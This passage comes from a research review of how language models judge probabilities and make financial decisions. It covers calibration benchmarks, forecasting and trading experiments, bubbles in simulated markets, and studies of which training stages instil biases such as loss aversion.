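Two measures of calibration are common. *Expected calibration error* groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. If a model's stated confidence is 90% for a group of answers and 70% of them are right, the gap is 20 points. The *Brier score* is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lower score is better.

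A model can have low calibration error even when its confidence is uninformative. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence. Its calibration error is zero, but the user cannot use its confidence to identify which answers are more likely to be wrong. The Brier score penalises such a model, which would score 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while a model that reported 100% confidence in its correct answers and 0% in its wrong ones would score 0.

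*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private four-choice questions. Some were ordinary calculations or spatial puzzles. Others asked for a particular word in a famous book, or for facts that nobody could work out, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a given day. A random guesser who always reports 25% confidence would score 0.1875.

| | Accuracy | Brier score |
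|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | – | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | – | 0.141 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | – | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models scored worse than the random guesser, because they were confident when wrong. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on the spatial and word questions, while Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. Larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones of the same generation, but newer ones were not always better than older ones.

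After accounting for average accuracy, the scores suggest that the human volunteer had a better sense than Gemini 3.1 Pro of which answers were wrong. If Gemini had always reported its average accuracy as its confidence, it would have scored 0.143, and varying its confidence improved on that by 0.04. The volunteer would have scored 0.208 by always reporting their average accuracy, and improved on that by 0.10. But this was one person, who had internet access and one minute per question.

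Small models can be much more overconfident. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested several on hard ten-choice questions, where they answered 16% to 29% correctly. Their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. It was also 25 to 60 points above the probability the models had assigned to their chosen answer when generating it. A model generates its stated confidence as text, which need not match that internal probability.

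*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found well-calibrated information about accuracy in models' activations, but in a direction almost unrelated to the one that controls stated confidence. Using this information to adjust stated confidence reduced calibration error by a factor of four to seven. So a model may have usable information about its own reliability that doesn't reach the user.

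Calibration also varies with language. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), stated confidence and internal probability were about equally well calibrated on general-knowledge questions in English. In African languages, the calibration error was 0.56 for stated confidence and 0.43 for internal probability. A good result in English is therefore weak evidence about the advice a speaker of another language would get.

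### Errors that people share and errors peculiar to models

The table groups the errors by how they compare with human errors. The last column matters most, because a resemblance between errors on two different tasks can mislead.

| Error | Comparison with people | Did people and models do the same task? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the prior (GPT-3.5) | Shared | Yes, the bingo cages |
| Rating a combination above one of its parts (GPT-5) | Shared, but people also make the stronger error | Yes, the election questions |
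| Exaggerating group differences | Partly shared; models may also invent differences | Yes for the invented differences, no for the survey exaggeration |
| Overconfidence | Shared by many models, reversed in some | Only one person |
| Choosing poor evidence | Worse in models | Yes, the four buttons |
| Dependence on wording and order | Apparently stronger in models | Yes, in two studies |
| Consistent leans in opposite directions | Apparently peculiar to models | No |
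| Excessive agreement with the user | Unknown | No |

*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) also compares how wording affects models and people. In it, models simulated participants who changed their minds about topics such as universal basic income. The wording of the statement had no significant effect on how far people moved, but it did affect the results from Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B on at least one topic each. In one comparison, Claude's simulated participants shifted by 0.50 under one wording and 0.13 under the other, while people shifted by 0.43 and 0.36. These models were imitating people, so the result may not apply to probabilities they give as their own.

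The evidence for this sorting is strongest for older models and simple tasks, where researchers have good human data, and much weaker for the newest models. Potash did not test people on the total-probability items, and they might also answer differently when the wording changes. Each model's overall lean in one direction is also small, and most of its persistent error varies from item to item.

The models leaned in opposite directions, which still counts against a single human-like explanation. The items with linked claims involve judging a combination, and people tend to overestimate the probability of combinations. Haiku's and DeepSeek's direct answers were also higher than their own estimates for the parts implied, but Gemini's were lower. Lowering all three models' answers to correct for the human error would therefore make Haiku and DeepSeek more consistent but Gemini less consistent.

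## Forecasting, investing and trading tasks

Investors usually show a model a price history and ask for a forecast, an amount to invest or a trade, rather than asking about urns or bingo cages. A forecast reflects only the model's beliefs, so a systematic error in it is a belief error. An amount or a trade depends on both the forecast and the model's attitude to risk, and most trading studies record only the trade.

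### Forecasting a series with known persistence

Bini and colleagues took a forecasting task from *Overreaction in Expectations*, an experiment on people that Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues published in 2023. A computer generates a series in which

next value = ρ × current value + random shock

The persistence ρ is the share of the current deviation from average (here zero) that carries over to the next period. At ρ = 0 past values don't help predict the next one, and at ρ = 1 a shock never fades. The model sees a chart of 40 past values and forecasts the next two. It then sees one more value and forecasts again, for five rounds in all. Bini and colleagues ran 100 series for each of six values of ρ. From the forecasts, they estimated the model's *perceived persistence*, which is how strongly it expected the latest value to carry over.

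Suppose the true persistence, ρ, is 0.2 and the latest value is 40 above average. The right forecast is 8 above average, but a forecaster who perceives a persistence of 0.6 will predict 24 above average.

In one-step-ahead forecasts, the perceived persistence of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro was close to the true value. The smaller GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash overreacted as people do, most strongly when the true persistence was low. Limited data can't explain this overreaction. An estimate of a ρ of 0.2 from 40 values would typically be off by about 0.15, but in either direction, so the errors would largely cancel out over 100 series.

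The three larger models also overreacted when they forecast five steps ahead, and people's longer forecasts are worse too. However, the measure used, perceived persistence, magnifies small errors at this distance. With ρ = 0.2, a value 40 above average should fall to about 0.01 above average after five periods (40 × 0.2⁵). A model that forecasts 1 above average is wrong by only about 1, which is small compared with the shocks' standard deviation of 20. But its perceived persistence is the fifth root of 1/40, or about 0.48, instead of 0.2.

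In another version, Bini and colleagues gave the larger models the formula and told them that ρ lay between 0 and 1. The models' one-step forecasts became more biased. The same information had no effect on people's forecasts.

### Forecasting stock returns

Real returns have no known ρ, so researchers compare forecasts with what happened next. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o on 1,283 past contests from Forcerank, a website where people ranked ten stocks by their expected return over the next week. The model received 12 weeks of returns for each stock without names or dates, which made the outcomes hard to recall.

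Both people and GPT-4o gave higher rankings to stocks that had recently done well. People gave the latest week about three times as much weight as the week before, and GPT-4o gave it more than ten times as much. GPT-4o also extrapolated from price charts. The stocks tended to reverse their recent moves, so extrapolating tended to produce wrong forecasts. Finance journals have documented such reversals since 1990, and GPT-4o's training data probably included some of this research.

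GPT-4o only partly resembled people. It reacted more to recent gains than to recent losses, whereas people did the opposite. Past returns explained 35% of the variation in its rankings, against 3% for people, which is unsurprising because people also had news and other information that the model lacked.

In a second test, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o up to ten years of monthly returns for each of about 10,000 combinations of stock and month. They asked it for the expected return in the next month, a low value that the return had a one-in-ten chance of falling below, and a high value that it had a one-in-ten chance of exceeding.

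| | Result |
|---|---|
| Average return in the data shown | 1.4% a month |
| GPT-4o's average forecast | 2.2% a month |
| Average return that followed | 1.1% a month |
| Returns inside GPT-4o's 80% ranges | 76.9% |
| Returns inside ranges copied from the past data | 79.0% |
| Market returns inside company executives' 80% ranges | 36% |

The forecasts were far too optimistic. Compounded over a year, 2.2% a month is about 30%, and 1.1% is about 14%. Fewer than one forecast in 200 was negative.

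GPT-4o's ranges were nearly the right width, but the comparison with executives makes the model look better than it should. The executives had forecast the whole stock market in an earlier survey, and they were not given ten years of data on which to base a range. GPT-4o did slightly worse than copying the 10th and 90th percentiles of the returns in its prompt. So a model can describe the spread of past returns well and still be badly wrong about the average, which matters more for deciding how much to invest.

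### How much to invest after seeing a chart

Bini and colleagues adapted their investment task from *Decision Weights for Experimental Asset Prices Based on Visual Salience* (Bose, Cordes and colleagues, 2022). The task uses price charts of 1,000 American stocks from 2017. For each chart, the model decides how much of 1,000 units of money to put into the stock for 12 months, and the rest goes into a safe bank account. Each of six models did this four times per chart.

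Bose's group used a machine-learning algorithm to estimate how much attention each daily return attracts on a price chart, then averaged the returns, using these estimates as weights. A stock scores high on this *visual salience* measure if the days that attract the most attention had high returns. People invested more in such stocks, even after the researchers controlled for prospect theory.

Salience had a more positive relationship with the amounts invested by GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro than with those invested by their smaller counterparts, although for GPT-4 the difference was not significant on the main measure. Bini and colleagues conclude that larger models have more human-like preferences. But the smaller models invested less in stocks with high salience, so a larger model could show this difference by avoiding these stocks less, without being attracted to them.

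It is also debatable whether salience affects preferences at all. Someone who notices a steep rise may expect it to continue and invest more because of that belief. The task doesn't measure what return the model expects. Bini and colleagues explain the smaller models' behaviour through expected returns, arguing that a rational investor should hold fewer eye-catching stocks if other investors overpay for them. Treating salience as a matter of preference in the large models but of expected returns in the small ones would need separate evidence.

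### Traders in a laboratory market

In a market, a trader must also consider what others will pay. Economists have studied this since the 1980s using an artificial share whose value everyone can calculate. In one version, the share pays 0.4 or 1.0 units each period with equal probability, an average of 0.7, while cash earns 5%. At the end, the experimenter buys back every share for 14. One period before the end, the share is worth (14 + 0.7) / 1.05 = 14, and the same calculation gives 14 for every earlier period. A risk-averse trader should pay a little less. Paying much more makes sense only for traders who expect to resell at a higher price or who like risk.

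Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, ran this market with 20 copies of one model at a time and compared six models with 19 human markets. The average human price was typically about 21 units away from 14. Prices were within about 1 unit of 14 in the Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o markets, and about 5 units away in those of GPT-3.5, the least accurate model.

*Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) tested 14 models with the same share and found much larger errors for some of them. The typical distance of the price from 14 was 4.3 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5.3 for GPT-4o, and more than 10 for GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B. DeepSeek V3 priced the share almost perfectly. The two studies differ in the number of periods and in details of the prompt, so a model's tendency to form bubbles evidently depends on the set-up.

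Ouyang and Sui stated in the prompt that the share's value was 14 at all times, so the bubbles did not come from ignorance of it. When the price was above 14, the agents more often wrote in their notes about buying an overpriced share to sell it to someone else later. The agents also extrapolated, raising their forecast of the return over the next ten periods by 4 to 6 percentage points after a rise of 10% in the latest period.

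### Selling winners too early

Investors often sell shares that have gained value and keep those that have lost value. Economists call this the *disposition effect* and often attribute it to preferences, since the purchase price should not affect the decision to sell. But someone who expects prices to return to their earlier level would trade the same way. Ouyang and Sui could test this explanation because every agent also forecast prices. With their fullest controls, agents holding a gain were 3.9 percentage points more likely to be net sellers. Adjusting for the agents' own forecasts reduced this to 3.3 points. With fewer controls, the same adjustment reduced the effect from 5.0 to 1.6 points.

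Agents start with four shares, and the study treats 14 as their purchase price. If an agent has bought no others, its shares therefore show a gain exactly when they are overpriced, which is also when a rational trader would want to sell. This weakens the test, and adjusting for forecasts removes the problem only if the forecasts fully capture what the agent believes. The study also had no human participants, so it can't show whether the effect is larger or smaller than in people.

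Evidence from realistic markets suggests the opposite. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) found that models trading American stocks preferred to sell those furthest below their highest price of the past year. An investor with the disposition effect would tend to keep such stocks, although that effect is defined relative to the purchase price, not the yearly high.

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that traded cryptocurrencies for their users. About 43% of positions gained at least 3% at some point within 24 hours, but almost half of those closed at a loss. If anything, these agents seem to have sold winners too late, though in a volatile market many positions will rise and then fall whatever the trader does. Stronger evidence comes from a mechanical rule for closing positions, which would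 have earned 0.39% more per position.

### Bubbles made only of forecasts

In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) removed trading altogether. Six agents forecast the price of an asset for 50 periods, and the price follows from their forecasts:

price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is also the asset's fundamental value. If everyone forecasts 600, the price is 574, so high forecasts are nearly self-fulfilling. The agents only make forecasts, and they earn more when those forecasts are accurate, so any bubble must come from their expectations. In the study, a bubble is a price that stays above 300 for at least three periods.

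| Forecasters | Markets with a bubble | Average price above 60 by | Periods for the price to halve after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 100% | 617% | 13.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 325% | 8.6 |
| Humans | 83% | 240% | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 212% | 12.3 |
| o3 | 100% | 142% | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 26% | – |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 1% | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% | – |

The human results come from six groups in a 2008 experiment by Cars Hommes and colleagues. Qwen3-14B produced fairly similar results, but its bubbles grew faster and burst more slowly.

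Weak models mostly formed no bubbles because they did not extrapolate aggressively enough, and the strongest calculated that the asset was worth 60. The models in between were the most prone to bubbles. One of them, Qwen3-14B, stopped forming bubbles when Saxena and colleagues switched off its reasoning. Reasoning had moved choices towards the highest average payoff when the odds were stated, but here it enabled this model to project a trend.

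A forecast of 60 isn't always best, however. If five agents always forecast 600 and the sixth always forecasts 60, the price is about 489, and the sixth agent is wrong by more than 400. When the researchers placed Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5 Mini among five Qwen3-14B agents, each stopped forecasting 60 and began to follow the trend. Gemini reasoned about what the others would forecast and earned 536 of a possible 1,300 points per period, compared with 320 for GPT-5 Mini. Gemini also made the price swings sharper. Extrapolation is an error when returns reverse, as in the Forcerank contests, but it can be accurate when everyone else extrapolates.

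Bubbles also formed in about half of 50 markets that mixed six different models, only two of which formed bubbles on their own. Testing each model separately would not have predicted this.

### Trading contests

Trading contests on real prices measure how much money models make, which is what investors care about most. Early results looked encouraging. In *StockBench* (2025), most models beat a buy-and-hold portfolio over four months of simulated trading. The portfolio gained 0.4%, while several models gained over 2%, and the models' largest losses from a peak were smaller than the portfolio's. Models trained to reason did not reliably do better than others. *When Agents Trade* (2025) also reported profitable live trading, but results varied widely. One trading program lost 39% on Tesla shares when it ran on GPT-4.1 and gained 22% when it ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash. In *LiveTradeBench* (2025),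 which covered American stocks and a prediction market, models that users rated highly in conversation were not necessarily better traders.

Wang shows why such results are weak evidence of skill. He tested six models on 56 large American companies in three periods. Every five trading days, the model received prices, market indicators and news, and could hold up to ten stocks or keep cash. The figures below are percentage returns over the whole period, averaged across runs in which Wang hid the names and dates.

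| | 2026, rising market | 2022, falling market | 2020, crash and rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1 | +0.4 | +25.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8 | −3.7 | +0.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +7.2 | −5.3 | +16.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3 | −8.4 | +13.7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +2.4 | +1.4 | +7.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6 | −1.6 | +10.6 |
| S&P 500 fund | +12.1 | −18.6 | +17.2 |
| Simple trend-following rule | +19.0 | −5.9 | +67.4 |

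All six models beat the S&P 500 fund in 2022 and trailed it in 2026, in both cases because they held a lot of cash. On average they had 44% of their money in stocks in 2022 and 57% in 2026. Two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, more than half the gap between the best and worst models in 2026. A two-point lead in a single four-month contest could therefore easily be luck.

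Wang separated stock picking from general exposure by estimating how much of each run's return came from holding the market and certain types of stock, such as growth stocks. The rest of the return, called *alpha*, could reflect skill at choosing stocks. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, and the average was −2.3% a year. Replacing each traded stock with a random one from the same sector produced about equally good decisions. The actively trading models preferred stocks with good news, but the news scores were almost unrelated to returns over the following week. Two models that traded without headlines earned about as much as they had with them.

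This result also holds for more capable models. In *Quant-Arena*, Qian, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, write programs that score 3,042 Chinese stocks. Each model could test up to five versions on data from 2022 and 2023, and the researchers then ran its final program on data from 2024. Of the 38 programs across all models and reasoning settings, 13 made money, and only one, which returned 18.4%, beat the average stock's return of 17.1%. Trading costs were deducted from the programs' returns but not from the average stock's.

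GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score, though its best-scoring program returned only 10.7%. This program bought stocks only when the market had recently risen and held cash on 75% of trading days, so it avoided a fall of almost 30% early in the year but missed most of the rebound. Most of the other models had some skill at ranking stocks, but not at the top of the list, where the programs bought. For six of the nine, the stocks that earned the most were in the second- or third-lowest tenth of the ranking, and returns fell towards the top.

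None of these contests included human traders, so they can't show whether people would have made the same mistakes.

### Bad forecast or odd attitude to risk?

In the 2020 crash, Wang's agents had 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak and 14% at its lowest point. By the end of June, after most of the rebound, they were back at only 42%. This looks like panic, but a standard formula from the economist Robert Merton suggests other explanations. An investor who maximises a common form of expected utility should hold

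share in stocks = expected return above cash / (risk aversion × variance)

The variance is the square of the volatility. With an expected return of 6% above cash, a volatility of 20% and a risk aversion of 3, the share is 0.06 / (3 × 0.04) = 50%. An investor who is half as risk-averse but expects only 3% also holds 50%, so we can't infer an investor's forecast or attitude to risk from the holding alone.

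The share fell from 69% to 14%, a roughly fivefold drop. The agents could have cut their expected return to a fifth, which might be a belief error, or become five times as risk-averse, which would be a strange change of preference. They could also have kept both the same and responded to volatility, since a 2.2-fold rise would be enough to explain the drop. Volatility rose by more than that in March 2020, so selling near the bottom was costly in hindsight but not necessarily irrational. The prompt also labelled the state of the market, for example as "risk-off", and the agents may just have followed the label.

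Asking each agent for its expected return and its uncertainty before every trade would help distinguish these explanations. Ouyang and Sui collected the agents' price forecasts, but not how uncertain the agents were about them. An agent in their market that forecasts a rise but doesn't buy could be unusually averse to risk or unusually uncertain about its forecast.

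## Experiments on causes and corrections

Knowing the cause of a bias helps in correcting it. Models learn from text in which people describe their choices, and may repeat those choices. Tuning on human feedback could also reward answers that match the raters' tastes. A third possible factor is that models have become better at calculating. This would correct their probability judgements but not their preferences, because calculation cannot show that a taste is wrong.

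Bini and colleagues suggest that human feedback and better calculation explain their results, but they did not test either explanation and could hardly have done so with their data. Developers had used human feedback on all twelve models, including the oldest, so feedback could explain the trend only if its amount or kind had changed, and the study measures neither. The explanation based on calculation also needs amending. Switching on reasoning moved models' choices between gambles towards the highest average payoff, so calculation evidently changes answers about preferences too, at least when there is something to calculate.

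### Copying choices that reveal no preference

Yechiam and Tarabeih tested imitation with GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B. They told the models that two invented currencies, the Tenit and the Tana, had exactly the same value, but that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, 26 Tenits to 28 Tanas, and so on. The models then chose between a sure amount in one currency and a lottery that paid either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas. Because the currencies are equal, the lottery is always worth 10. The researchers swapped the two names in half the runs.

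When the sure amount was also 10, 37.5% of the simulated participants took it when it was in the currency people favoured but not when it was in the other one. They lost nothing by following the crowd, and doing so might even be sensible, since people could have an unstated reason for liking Tenits.

A second experiment removed that justification by telling the models that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas and 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas. Anyone would make these choices if the currencies were equal, so they show only that 11 Tanas are not worth more than 12 Tenits. The models still favoured the Tenit, and in every explanation GPT-4o inferred that people preferred it. The effect was 0.72 standard deviations, which is fairly large. The paper gives the effect in the first experiment as 0.61 in one place and 0.82 in another. On either figure, choices that revealed no preference between the currencies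 influenced the models about as much as choices that revealed a real one.

The prompts' wording may explain part of this. Both prompts included the claim that people "tend to treat them differently" before listing the choices, so a cooperative reader would look for a preference. People might make the same mistake, but Yechiam and Tarabeih did not give them the task.

Copying was less common when it cost more money. With a sure amount of only 5, half the value of the lottery, the share of runs that followed the human preference in the first experiment fell from 37.5% to 17.0%. So both imitation and calculation affect the choice, and some runs still followed the human preference when this meant giving up half the money.

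### Copying a bias from a research paper

Yechiam and Tarabeih then studied loss aversion, using the coin tosses that win $6 or lose between $2 and $7. Before choosing, the models read about a fictitious experiment. In one version, the participants were loss-averse, and 60% rejected even the toss that wins $6 or loses $5. In the other, they were gain-seeking, and 65% accepted a toss that wins or loses $6. The stated number of participants was either 10,583 or 43.

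In another study, the models read the abstract of a real analysis of loss aversion, and GPT-4o also read whole papers. The table shows the average loss aversion (λ) in the models' own choices after reading.

| What the model read first | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| 10,583 loss-averse people | 1.26 | 1.74 |
| 43 loss-averse people | 1.22 | 1.74 |
| 10,583 gain-seeking people | 1.07 | 0.94 |
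| 43 gain-seeking people | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| Abstract with a human λ of 1.96 | 1.79 | 1.17 |
| Abstract with a human λ of 1.07 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Full paper with a human λ of 1.96 | 1.52 | – |
| Full paper with a human λ of 1.07 | 1.08 | – |
| Nothing | 1.09 | – |

The number of participants made almost no difference, although a 60% majority among 43 people is weak evidence. If opinion were evenly split, at least 60% of a group that size would reject the toss by chance about one time in nine.

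The paper with the highest λ describes loss aversion as a bias and as "disproportionate", yet the models made the most loss-averse choices after reading it. GPT-4o accepted about twice as many tosses after reading the abstract with a λ of 1.07 as after reading the one with 1.96. The difference was only 9% for Qwen, and it was 51% for GPT-4o with the full papers.

These last results have a serious weakness, because the prompt told the models to answer "using *only* the information provided below". A paper about how people bet contains no other guide to whether to accept a bet, so a model that followed the instruction had little basis for doing anything except betting like the people in the paper. The models also copied the fictitious participants without this instruction, but the text about them did not label their behaviour as a bias. The claim that models copy a bias *despite* the label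 therefore rests on the study with the instruction.

Cost did not limit the effect as simply here. For GPT-4o, the description of the participants mattered most when the possible loss was $5, where refusing gives up 50 cents on average, and less at $6, where refusing costs nothing on average. Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that the model was already slightly loss-averse, so it was indifferent at a loss below $6. But when given nothing to read, the model had a λ of 1.09, almost exactly what the coin-toss rule gives for an expected-value maximiser that declines ties. Such a model would refuse the $6 toss anyway, so the description would have little effect there.

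All these experiments describe the human behaviour in the prompt. They show how a model responds to a report it is given there, and only suggest what it learned from the millions of reports in its training text. They apply more directly to an assistant that searches for articles before answering a question about money.

Yechiam and Tarabeih also tried a correction, which was to make GPT-4o answer all six tosses together. The description then changed the model's choices only where the possible gain and loss were equal. Setting similar decisions side by side seems to make the disadvantage of copying easier to detect.

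### Which stage of training is responsible?

Researchers can also look for causes by comparing models before and after a stage of training. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, found stronger biases in models that had gone through *instruction tuning*, in which a model learns from examples of instructions and good responses. They tested the decoy effect (an inferior third option changes the choice between two others), the certainty effect (sure outcomes get too much weight) and belief bias (an argument seems valid because its conclusion is believable).

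That result seemed to show that tuning caused the biases, but Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They swapped the tuning data between two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose original tuning had changed some of their biases in opposite directions. In the table, a positive score means that the model is biased in the same direction as humans.

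| | OLMo before tuning | OLMo after | T5 before tuning | T5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

They tuned each model on its own data and on the other's, with three random seeds for each combination, and measured 32 biases in every resulting model. If the tuning data cause the biases, models tuned on the same data should have similar scores. If the initial training on text causes them, scores should be similar among models that share that initial training.

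The starting point mattered more than the tuning data. Itzhak and colleagues measured grouping with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when the members of a group resemble each other more than they resemble outsiders. The score was 0.104 when they grouped the models by starting point, 0.028 by tuning data and 0.014 at random. Even 0.104 is low, so the groups overlap a good deal. On average, models with different starting points were only about 12% further apart than models with the same one.

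OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, so their training text may not be the whole explanation. But the pattern reappeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned.

The two studies are compatible. Scores before tuning are close to zero, so tuning clearly brings these biases out, but the starting point seems to have more influence on which biases appear and in which direction. Itzhak and colleagues attribute both the certainty effect, which concerns preferences, and belief bias, which is an error of reasoning, to the initial training. On both biases, most models kept the direction of their starting point after the swap. These results give no evidence that preferences come from one stage and beliefs from another.

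The swap doesn't test the conjecture about human feedback either, because the tuning data consisted of example answers and not ratings. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, seem to come closer, with a comparison of base models, instruction-tuned models and models they call "RLHF-aligned". They gave each model random pairs of lotteries and tested how well the best of many utility functions could predict its choices:

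| Model | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 69.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 93.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 82.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 73.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 60.1% |

Instruction tuning made choices more systematic. The last two models are the "RLHF-aligned" ones, but one is a mathematics model and the other learned by imitating a larger reasoning model, so their low scores are weak evidence about the effect of human feedback. Wang and colleagues note that reasoning models often got stuck and gave no final answer, which may be why this small reasoning model looks erratic even though larger ones followed the average payoff closely.

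None of these studies tested the conjecture directly. To do so, researchers could train a copy of an instruction-tuned model further on human ratings, then ask the original and the copy the same questions about preferences and beliefs.

### Instructions and warnings in the prompt

The easiest correction for someone who uses a commercial model is a better prompt. Bini and colleagues tested several prompts on their twelve models. The table shows the change in the share of rational answers, in percentage points.

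| Addition to the prompt | Questions | Change | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Think of yourself as a rational investor" who uses expected utility | Preferences | +4.3 | No addition |
| The same | Beliefs | +3.3 | No addition |
| "Think of yourself as a real-world retail investor" | Preferences | −3.9 | No addition |
| Rational investor, plus a four-step procedure | Three on prospect theory | −10 | Rational investor only |
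| Rational investor, plus a summary of prospect theory and a warning | Three on prospect theory | −29 | Rational investor only |

The rational-investor sentence helped a little with both kinds of question, though its effect on beliefs was significant only at the 10% level. Bini and colleagues argue that it works by making models more confident and more analytical. Models given the sentence labelled their own reasoning as analytical more often, and the effect on preferences almost vanished after adjusting for this label and for stated confidence. But in the template, the choice comes first and the label last, so the label can't have caused the choice and may only describe it.

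In the four-step procedure, the model was told to list every possible level of wealth, compute the utility of each with a concave function, weight the utilities by their probabilities and add them up. The 10-point drop is not statistically significant, so the safest conclusion is that the procedure did not help.

The model had little chance to apply the procedure, because it still had to choose before writing any explanation. When wealth is low, a concave utility function can also justify refusing the bet on winning $110 or losing $100, so a model that applied the procedure correctly could still be marked "human-like".

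The most striking result came from the summary, which listed the main findings of prospect theory, such as that people weigh losses more heavily than gains, and ended with an instruction to avoid these mistakes. Rational answers fell by 29 points and human-like answers rose by about 20, although the rise is significant only at the 10% level.

Bini and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload. The imitation experiments suggest another explanation, that the models copied the way of choosing described in the summary despite the warning. Length alone can't explain why GPT-4o's loss aversion depended on which abstract it read. Giving models an equally long summary of research in which people chose rationally could separate the two explanations. If overload caused the fall, that summary should cause an equally large one.

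Warning a model about a bias sometimes helps. Huang and colleagues found that debiasing prompts greatly reduced the habit of picking the first option, but lowered accuracy by 4.4 points on their judgement questions, which cover both beliefs and preferences. Telling a model to ignore the order of the options gives it a specific instruction, while telling it that heuristics can mislead does not supply the right answer.

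### What extended reasoning repairs

Sun, Wang and colleagues devised a way to separate the harm done by a wrong probability from the harm done by using a probability badly. They ask for the probability and the choice separately, then split the total loss:

total loss = loss from the stated belief + loss from departing from that belief

Suppose a borrower has a 30% chance of defaulting, a bad loan costs the lender 80, and turning away a good borrower costs 20. The expected cost is 0.3 × 80 = 24 for lending and 0.7 × 20 = 14 for refusing, so the lender should refuse. Lending would raise the expected cost by 10. With these costs, the lender should refuse whenever the chance of default is above 20%.

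| Stated probability of default | Choice | Total loss | From the belief | From departing from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Lend | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 25% | Lend | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 15% | Refuse | 0 | 10 | −10 |

The first model makes a sensible choice given its forecast, but the forecast is bad. The other two have a belief-choice gap, meaning that their choices don't follow their forecasts. The second model doesn't follow its forecast even though the forecast is good enough, and the third makes the right choice only because it doesn't follow its forecast.

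With reasoning off, GPT-5.5 often failed to act on its own probabilities, even in the simplest problems. At medium reasoning, it made no costly errors in those problems. Sun, Wang and colleagues also gave the model the probability, so it only had to apply the costs. It then reliably chose the better action at medium reasoning, but did so in only 87% to 90% of cases with reasoning off.

Extended reasoning therefore improves how models turn probabilities into choices more than it improves the probabilities themselves, which still led to costly mistakes in the harder problems. These problems don't measure preferences, because the questions stated the costs. In gambles without stated costs, reasoning shifts choices towards expected value, which is an improvement only for a user who wants to ignore risk.

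None of these studies gave a model a calculator or let it run code. Either should help with algebra slips like those GPT-4 made in the bingo-cage task, but can't help a model that enters the wrong probability.

### Training on beliefs and decisions

Sun, Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train models on the two parts separately. One version of the training rewarded accurate probabilities, using the formula 1 − (stated probability − true probability)². Another rewarded good decisions and ignored the stated probability.

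Training models on beliefs made their beliefs more accurate but did not always lead to better decisions. When models were trained on decisions, they made better decisions without forming more accurate beliefs, perhaps because they learned to go directly from the evidence to an action. A bank that trained a model only on lending decisions could therefore get good decisions but unreliable default probabilities.

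Training models on probabilities and decisions together improved both, and the gains carried over to costs and types of decision that were not in the training data. But the gains depended on asking for the probability and the decision in the same format as in training.

The choice of training answers also matters. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, studied models that recommend flights to a user with unknown tastes. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, stops and price, and is then shown which one the user wanted. One copy of Gemma 2 9B had been trained on the user's true choices, and another on the recommendations of a program that applies Bayes' rule to the choices so far.

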